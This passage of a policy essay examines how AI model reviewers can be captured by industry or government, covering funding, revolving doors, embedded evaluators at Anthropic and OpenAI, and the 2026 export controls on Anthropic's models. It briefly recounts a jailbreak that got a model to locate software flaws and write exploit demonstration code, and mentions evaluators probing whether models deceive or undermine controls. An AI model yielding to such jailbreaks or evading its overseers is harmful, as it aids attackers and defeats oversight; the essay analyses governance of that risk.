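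It would be hard to prove that the fees made the office lenient, because the office was also small and its staff believed in light supervision. But a reviewer that would lose an eighth of its income if one company left has an obvious reason to keep that company happy. The problem could be worse in AI. If five developers split the cost of a reviewer equally, each would supply 20 per cent of its income.

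A user fee also makes little sense for a voluntary test, because it would charge a developer for cooperating. It can work only if the review is mandatory and the developer cannot choose the reviewer.

### Appropriations, levies and pooled funds

Congress funds CAISI, so developers cannot threaten to withhold its money, but they can lobby to keep its budget small. Congress sets that budget every year, so it does not grow automatically when there are more models to review.

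The NRC combines the two methods. Congress sets its budget, and the commission recovers nearly all of the money from the industry. It charges applicants roughly $300 an hour for its staff's time and collects an annual fee of around $5 million for each operating reactor. Hourly charges tie the budget to the workload, but they also give companies a reason to complain about every extra question, because each one adds to their bill.

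A levy spreads the cost of reviews over an industry without tying payment to any one review. A levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002, after auditors had approved false accounts for companies that paid them. Listed companies and investment funds, rather than the auditors, pay for most of its work, in proportion to their size. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget, which was close to $400 million in 2025. An AI levy could work the same way, charging each developer according to its revenue or use of computing power.

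A large company that pays a levy can still lobby to reduce it. But the levy removes the company's influence over individual reviews, because the company owes the same amount whether its latest model passes or fails.

Private assessors can be paid from a pooled fund instead of directly by the companies they assess, as auditors in Gujarat were. In AI, several developers and charities set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research in 2023, but contributions were voluntary and the developers decided how much to give. A pool protects assessors only if members cannot leave or cut their payments after a bad report.

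### What the reviewers have to spend

ABC News put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Sexton gives $15 million. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million. The same figure appears in the original draft of a House proposal, the Great American AI Act, and in a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

| Reviewer | Money | Who provides it |
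|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million to $15 million a year | Congress |
| CAISI, as proposed | At least $100 million a year | Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) | British government |
| METR | About $71 million pledged in six months | Donors |
| Accenture, working with Anthropic | About $2 billion expected over five years | The two companies |

METR, a nonprofit with no public powers, raised several times as much money in the six months to August 2026 as CAISI's annual budget. The British institute's budget figure comes from the institute itself. British ministers have protected that budget fairly well since they founded the institute in 2023.

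Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over the next five years. This is the largest sum, but it is hard to compare with the others because some of it will go on tools and training, not on reviewing Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also said pooled or government funding would be better.

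Anthropic was right to acknowledge the problem, since it chose and pays its evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. Accenture has a further interest because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Donors can have views of their own, and some people who give to AI safety made their money at AI companies. Their influence is harder to trace than a fee, but donors, unlike AI companies, don't risk losing a product launch over an unfavorable report.

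If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and recovered the money from the developers of the 20 frontier models assumed earlier, each review would cost $5 million. That is close to the fee for a new drug and too little to make any developer abandon a frontier model. The choice between taxes and a levy therefore matters more for the reviewer's independence than for the developers' finances. A compulsory levy under a budget fixed for several years seems the best of the four methods.

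### What happens when reviewers change sides

The prospect of a better-paid job later may influence a reviewer more than a good current salary. The evidence on this varies a lot by field.

In a 2018 study, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked at American patent examiners. Examiners decide whether an application deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. Supervisors assign applications largely by technical subject, so the study could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. Across more than a million decisions, examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

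Later patents cited the extra grants less often, which suggests that the grants were worse and that examiners hadn't simply joined firms that filed better applications. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. This didn't require a bargain, because an examiner who wanted a job only had to avoid annoying potential employers.

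In a 2016 study in the *BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA medical reviewers who had assessed drugs for cancer and blood disorders between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 (58 per cent) later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

That figure shows only that the reviewers moved, though people often cite it as evidence of capture. Bien and Prasad did not compare decisions made by reviewers who left for industry with decisions made by colleagues who stayed. Few other employers can use the knowledge of a doctor who specialises in cancer drugs. The study does establish that a job in industry is a realistic prospect for a reviewer.

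Evidence from bank supervision suggests that examiners don't trade leniency for jobs. In 2014 David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of published CVs to track moves between American banks and their regulators. They found more movement in both directions when regulators were taking more enforcement actions. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have moved to banks when enforcement was weak.

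They think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire former examiners for their knowledge of the rules. Examiners can then improve their job prospects by being expert and demanding. The study tracked flows of workers by state, not individual examiners' decisions, so it is weaker evidence about personal favours than the patent study. Schooling also has a drawback, because officials may come to prefer complicated rules that only they can explain.

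The effect of a reviewer's job prospects probably depends on what the next employer wants. Patent law firms benefit from friendly treatment, while banks facing strict enforcement need people who understand it. AI developers want people who can find a model's dangerous abilities, so a tester who finds more of them looks like a better hire. That favours the schooling explanation. But there are only about five leading developers, and a tester who delays one company's launch may worry about becoming unwelcome at all of them.

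There will be too few reviews of AI models to show statistically whether testers favour future employers. Suppose that testers normally pass 50 per cent of models, but pass 57.5 per cent, or 15 per cent more, when the developer is a future employer. A conventional test would need about 700 decisions on future employers and 700 on other developers to detect the difference reliably. At 20 models a year, that would take 70 years. Governments will have to choose rules before then, using evidence from other fields.

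### Testers with shares in a developer

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, and a tester who used to work for one may still own some. The shares would hardly affect the tester's judgment in routine cases, but they could affect it a lot in the rare, serious cases that the review exists to catch. As a hypothetical example, a tester might hold $2 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion. A finding that costs the company $100 million would lower its value by 0.02 per cent, and the tester would lose $400. If a refused release cut the company's value by a tenth, the tester would lose $200,000.

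They also distort reviews of other companies. A tester with shares in one developer may gain when a competitor's model fails.

American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. An exemption covers small holdings of publicly traded shares, up to $15,000 in a case about a specific company, but not shares in a private company. Ethics rules usually keep officials out of cases that involve an employer they left within the past year.

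Recusal, which means stepping aside from a case, works well when a tester used to work for a developer but badly when the tester still owns shares in one. In an office with the 17 testers estimated earlier, three might have come from each of five developers. If testers stepped aside only from reviews of their former employer's models, 14 would remain for every review. If the 15 from developers had all kept their shares, and a finding about one developer affected the value of the others, all 15 would have to step aside from every review, leaving two.

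Selling the shares is therefore the better remedy. A federal official who has to sell can get a certificate that postpones the tax on the gain if the money goes into government bonds or broad investment funds. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, since the company may control when current and former employees can do so. CAISI should ask recruits to sell before they start, because otherwise a tester might need the permission of the company under review.

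These laws do not apply to private assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Both sets of rules are sensible, but the companies being assessed wrote them.

### Cooling-off periods and higher pay

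A cooling-off period restricts what an official may do for some time after leaving government, and American law sets several. Former officials may never represent a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops anyone from taking a job at the company.

Lead bank examiners face a stricter rule. Since 2005, they have had to wait a year before accepting pay from a bank whose examinations they led. Congress passed the rule after the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for it. The rule applies to the examiner whose judgement the bank had most reason to influence and does not restrict junior staff.

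Officials respond to such rules, though not always as legislators hoped. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used the payroll records of American federal employees to study a restriction that applies only above a certain salary, and found that an unusually large number earned just less than that amount. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent contact with well-paying industries, about a third of regulators appeared to be holding their pay down, giving up about 5 per cent of what they could have earned to stay exempt from the restriction. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

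That is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a later job influences officials while they are still in office. It is also a reason not to use a salary threshold. A restriction on AI testers should depend on their role in a review, which is harder for them to adjust than their salary.

A long ban on working for AI developers would deter good recruits. Several generations of frontier models come out in a year, so a year away would reduce a tester's value to employers more than it would a bank examiner's. The government could pay testers during the waiting period, as some banks and trading firms do with departing staff. It could also limit the ban to developers whose models the tester had reviewed in the past year, but in a market with five leading developers, the ban might still cover all of them.

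Higher pay makes outside jobs less tempting to reviewers but doesn't prevent them from taking one. The ordinary American federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, and the British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has made exceptions for other agencies, allowing the FDA to pay some scientific staff up to $400,000 (the president's salary) and bank regulators to set their own pay scales.

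Paying each of 17 testers an extra $300,000 a year would cost $5.1 million. That is half of CAISI's budget on the lower estimate, but about 5 per cent of the $100 million that Sexton proposes. The higher pay would not match what a developer can offer, but it would not need to, because some people will accept less money to do public work. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the raise increases what an honest tester stands to lose.

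For AI testers, the most promising combination is probably to require them to sell their shares, keep them away from a recent employer's models, impose a short paid waiting period on those who lead reviews, and raise pay substantially. A long ban without better pay would be cheaper for the government, but it might leave the office without skilled testers.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

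A reviewer can also come under a company's influence while still employed by the government, by spending years working in the company's offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to manage this risk since the late 1970s, when it began to station resident inspectors at power plants. Most sites now have at least two inspectors.

Federal regulations give these inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees. The company must provide an office for their exclusive use and may not tell its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. The NRC pays the inspectors but recovers the cost from the industry.

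Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors may normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. The limit is a compromise between giving them time to learn a complicated reactor and reducing the risk that they adopt the plant's habits and befriend its staff. NRC rules also forbid inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in nuclear companies.

Resident inspectors cannot catch everything, and they do not make the most important decisions. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors had been on site throughout. The NRC had also let the company postpone a shutdown during which it would have checked the lid for cracks. The commission's inspector general concluded that the NRC was strongly influenced by a wish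 to spare the owner the expense. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so moving inspectors from plant to plant would not have prevented it.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Bank examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had some of the same access, with less protection against becoming too familiar with the banks they supervised. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and reported in 2009.

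Beim found that examiners often suspected problems but did not press them. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings as they moved up the hierarchy. Supervisors also deferred to the banks, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information. One employee told him, "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

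Two dozen interviews cannot measure how common this was, and people who have just lived through a disaster may remember the warnings more clearly than they noticed them at the time. Beim did not compare resident examiners with office-based ones. But the behaviour he described closely resembles Kwak's cultural capture. His account also shows that rotation would have solved only part of the problem, because much of the pressure came from inside the New York Fed.

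Beim recommended encouraging dissent and hiring people willing to speak up, but a later case suggests that this was hard to do. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate conflict-of-interest policy, and alleged that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months and denied that her finding was the reason. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whose account was right.

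### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun admitting a team from METR. Six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

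Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. The first assessment to come out afterwards, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke its role at will, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

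The point about revocation is correct, since no law obliges Anthropic to keep hosting METR. Closeness is a reason for concern, but METR's conduct so far suggests that it has not become deferential. Within weeks of arriving, it had criticised Anthropic's risk report and announced that its own report left out most of its best evidence. Beim's findings suggest that the danger is greater later, once reviewers know the company's staff well.

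### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, similarly promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

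Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about an unreleased model, although the assessors will examine at least one. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee gets the complete version and can hear Transluce's complaints.

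Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

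NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that assessors also need OpenAI's involvement before they can talk substantively with employees outside an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

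Goodfire is the least like an examiner, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has a larger version of the patent examiner's problem.

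| Placement | Who can redact | Who can delay or block publication | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspectors at a nuclear plant | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC moves the inspector within seven years |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, on request, for confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | After four months |
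| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, on request, for non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay; no results on internal-only models | After six weeks |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest training run of one kind, so its scope sets the limit instead of a date.

Six weeks is too short for reviewers to start siding with the company, but it is also too short for them to learn how a large company works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for complaints. A series of short stays creates a further problem, because reviewers must report on one stay while they need the company's agreement to the next. Transluce will be in this position when it writes its first report, since it and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment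 with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the final terms. Transluce's promise to publish every request for access that OpenAI declines is a useful protection, because OpenAI would have to refuse in public.

Continuous assessment would bring back the risk of familiarity, so the NRC's practice of rotating inspectors would be worth copying. Its seven-year limit would be far too long in a field that changes this fast. Two years might be reasonable, with staff leaving at different times so that someone always remembers the previous model. But rotation needs enough people, and METR cannot replace six experts as easily as the NRC can replace an inspector.

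All the AI examiners described here are private. They cannot order a company to produce a document or delay a release, and their access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. If Anthropic locked out METR, it would be breaking a promise and METR could tell the public, whereas a nuclear plant that locked out its inspector would be breaking a federal regulation.

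## Political control of the reviewer

Governments, like companies, can misuse a review. Officials might clear a supporter's model quickly, hold back a critic's, or hint that approval would come sooner if the developer changed something unrelated to safety. Political control here means that the government in power repeatedly uses reviews to reward, punish or steer companies for reasons outside the reviewer's task.

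Politicians may properly influence a review in other ways. A president may, for example, tell testers to spend more time on biology and less on hacking, because that policy applies to every developer and voters can judge it. It is improper for politicians to decide individual cases for reasons they could not give openly. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving that an industry has captured a regulator also applies here, with officials' political aims in place of the industry's.

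Some ways of preventing capture by industry make political control easier. A reviewer with wide discretion can ignore rules that companies lobbied for, but it can also treat two similar models differently without explaining why. A reviewer close to the president has the rank to resist a powerful company, but the president's staff can also pressure it more easily. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this closeness can produce political control and industry capture at once, because the White House gains control over who gets a valuable technology and companies with access to the Oval Office gain an advantage over those without it.

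The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives an example. David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March, but he was reportedly instrumental in getting Trump to postpone Executive Order 14409 in May. He dropped his opposition once the period of government access was cut from 90 days to 30.

### The interventions of June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, offering Mythos only to a few partners who worked on cyber defence. American officials and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered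 the company's own foreign employees in the United States, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

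On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

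OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, after telling officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" at the time. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

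The government used export law in one intervention and a request in the other. Neither intervention came out of the review process in Executive Order 14409, because officials had not yet written the framework.

### The security case and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the controls by citing the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The danger was worth investigating because Mythos 5 was so good at hacking. On the first day, officials could not be sure how much of that ability people could use if they got past Fable's safeguards. Acting first and investigating afterwards is a defensible response to a report that the safeguards can be bypassed, if the investigation is quick.

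The legal basis was much weaker. Lutnick's letter relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

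Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. A person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say what the company has exported. The government could argue that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because export rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

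### What is known about the motive

Officials had already punished Anthropic once that year for refusing to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

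On 27 August a federal judge found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures were taken, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials eventually conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other developer's. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

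That ruling does not cover the June export controls, which another department imposed under another law. Any claim that those controls were also retaliation is an inference. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted that some people suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute. If Anthropic is right that other companies' models could do everything described in the Amazon report, the choice of target is hard to explain by security alone.

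Other evidence counts against retaliation. Allies of the administration denied any link. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the fault and that Fable would return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026), and it returned within three weeks. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, even though it had signed a contract with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treated OpenAI's case as showing that the government had a policy for the whole industry, not only for Anthropic. But the government did not treat the two companies equally, since it sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic a binding order after its launch.

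Alarm about a jailbreak is enough to explain the controls, but the earlier retaliation makes it reasonable to suspect a political motive. Outsiders cannot determine whether there was one because the government never published the evidence behind the June letter.

### The debate over de facto licensing

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI's negotiations with the government had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn to do it better. His account deserves some weight because his company had been through the process. But he gave it the day after OpenAI announced the wide release, and OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

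The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It mainly fears secret favouritism. It points out that under unpublished rules, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that they have done so. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

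The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes approval regulation of any kind but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways, because outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what made them safe enough, and a company has no formal way to appeal. Cato also claims that developers who refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case does not support this claim, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch. The case suggests that a developer can take part in the tests and still lose its model to an order from another department, which is more awkward for the scheme.

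Both organisations have a good case that the process works like licensing for the largest developers, even though the order disclaims licensing. It is hard for a developer to refuse a request two weeks after a competitor has lost its best product. But the government does not generally require developers to ask permission, and two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a system.

### Political decisions at the FDA

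Politicians can override technical grounds even in a formal regime like the FDA's, which Cato thinks at least ties decisions to those grounds. The FDA's handling of emergency contraception is an example. In December 2003 its outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women buy the Plan B pill without a prescription. In 2004, under a Republican president, the agency's leaders refused, against the view of their own reviewers, and in 2006 they allowed sales only to adults. In 2011, under a Democratic president, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg concluded that a newer version was safe for customers of any age, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled her the same day.

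In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, ordered the FDA to drop the age limit. He called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." The administration gave in that June, 12 years after campaigners first petitioned the agency. Hamburg had published her own conclusion when Sebelius overruled her, so it was easy to tell the political decision from the scientific one. An AI developer could win on the same kind of evidence, but its model would be obsolete long before a case that long ended.

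The FDA's national priority vouchers reward companies with faster reviews rather than penalising them with refusals. In June 2025 the agency announced that selected companies would get a decision on a drug in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. It issued the first nine vouchers that October and continued the programme in 2026. Congress had not created the programme, and its broad criteria included innovative cures, unmet medical needs, manufacturing in the United States and, later, lower prices. On 6 November 2025, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs, the same day Trump announced agreements with both companies to cut prices.

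Lowering drug prices is a legitimate aim, and the vouchers do not show that the FDA approved anything unsafe. But a drug's price has no bearing on whether it works. Once officials can offer faster reviews in return for other concessions, companies have a reason to please them on matters outside the review. Rewards are also harder to challenge than refusals, because a company that receives a faster review has no reason to object. A government could do the same with AI by offering faster clearance to developers that cut prices for federal agencies or build data centres in a favoured state.

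### Published criteria and written reasons

Public criteria let a company, a journalist or a judge compare how officials treated two similar models. In June 2026 the government and the industry had not agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed measure might have prevented the export controls.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score low on the first measure. The proposal is a sensible start, but companies drafted it, and they would gain from a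 scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor. A government that wants to avoid capture should write its own version and invite public comments. Publishing the scale is not enough by itself, since the voucher criteria were public and still left officials free to choose almost anyone.

Written reasons make a bad motive easier to prove. Anthropic won in August largely because officials had put their complaints about its public statements in writing. In June, by contrast, it had received a letter without details and some oral evidence. Officials who know a court will read their reasons may word them more carefully, so the technical staff should record their own findings before a political appointee decides. Anyone could then see where the decision differed from the staff's findings, as they could when Sebelius overruled Hamburg.

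### Time-limited orders

An order with no end date lets officials extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Let d be what each day off the market costs the developer, and t the number of days that officials can keep the model off the market without anyone else's consent. The developer will give in to an unrelated demand that costs it c if

c < d × t

If each day under an order cost the developer a hypothetical $5 million, an order that could last 180 days would make the developer accept any demand costing less than $900 million. A 14-day limit would reduce that to $70 million. US federal courts already use a 14-day limit for restraining orders issued without hearing the other side, though a judge can extend one for good cause.

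A 14-day order against Fable would have expired on 26 June. To keep the model offline after that, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence. Two weeks might have been too short if the jailbreak had been serious, because a fault can take longer than that to repair. A court should therefore be able to renew an order. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order on the same evidence when the first one expires.

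### What courts will review

Courts can give a company only limited protection when the government cites national security in reviewing a foreign investment. A committee of federal departments examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block or undo a purchase. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision.

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell four wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. Ralls had no chance to see or answer the evidence before the order. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) that this deprived the company of property without due process, and that it was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that the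 statute did not prevent a constitutional challenge to the procedure. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat. Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

The same court extended the rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that national security does not by itself excuse officials from giving advance notice. They must show specifically how it would do harm. A working jailbreak might justify issuing a first emergency order without notice, because attackers could use the jailbreak at once. Officials would find it much harder to justify withholding unclassified evidence from the developer in the weeks that followed.

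Judges are more reluctant to question the security judgement itself. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend another Pentagon designation of Anthropic, made under a separate statute. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at a hearing in May asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. A developer therefore has a better chance of proving an unfair procedure or an improper motive than of persuading a court that its model is safe.

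Export law gives companies even less recourse in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so a company has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The company may also prefer not to sue. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, challenged the June controls in court while Anthropic negotiated. The prospect of many later reviews can encourage a developer to be honest, but it can also discourage the developer from suing its reviewer. Requiring officials to ask a judge for any extension would solve that problem, because nobody would have to sue them.

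### Protection from dismissal

Congress used to protect the members of many regulatory commissions by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the export controls, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their protection too. These bodies presumably include the NRC, whose commissioners had similar formal protection, although Trump had already dismissed one of them in 2025.

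The governors of the Federal Reserve remain an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld their protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as a narrow one about a governor who had no chance to argue her case. A new AI regulator would have no comparable history to justify the same protection.

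The loss of protection from dismissal may matter less for AI than it seems. CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, never had this protection, and neither did the heads of the FDA and the EPA. Such protection would not have helped Hamburg, whose superior overruled her without dismissing her.

Congress can still require a minimum number of members or a large majority before a commission acts. On a five-member commission with no more than three members from the president's party, requiring four votes would give the other party a say in every decision. But the president could dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty, and the commission would then be unable to act. This would block every new model if the law required approval, or let every model through if the law allowed release after a missed deadline.

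Congress could also separate testing from deciding. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A body that only tested models and published its findings, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with accidents, might have a stronger case for protecting its members from dismissal, although the Court did not say where executive power ends. The president cannot dismiss the staff of a private assessor such as METR, so with access to the same model, they could report publicly if officials misrepresented a test.

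### Licensing and the First Amendment

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require government permission before speaking. Whether licensing a model counts as one depends first on whether the model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models and the text people create with those models, but not the weights.

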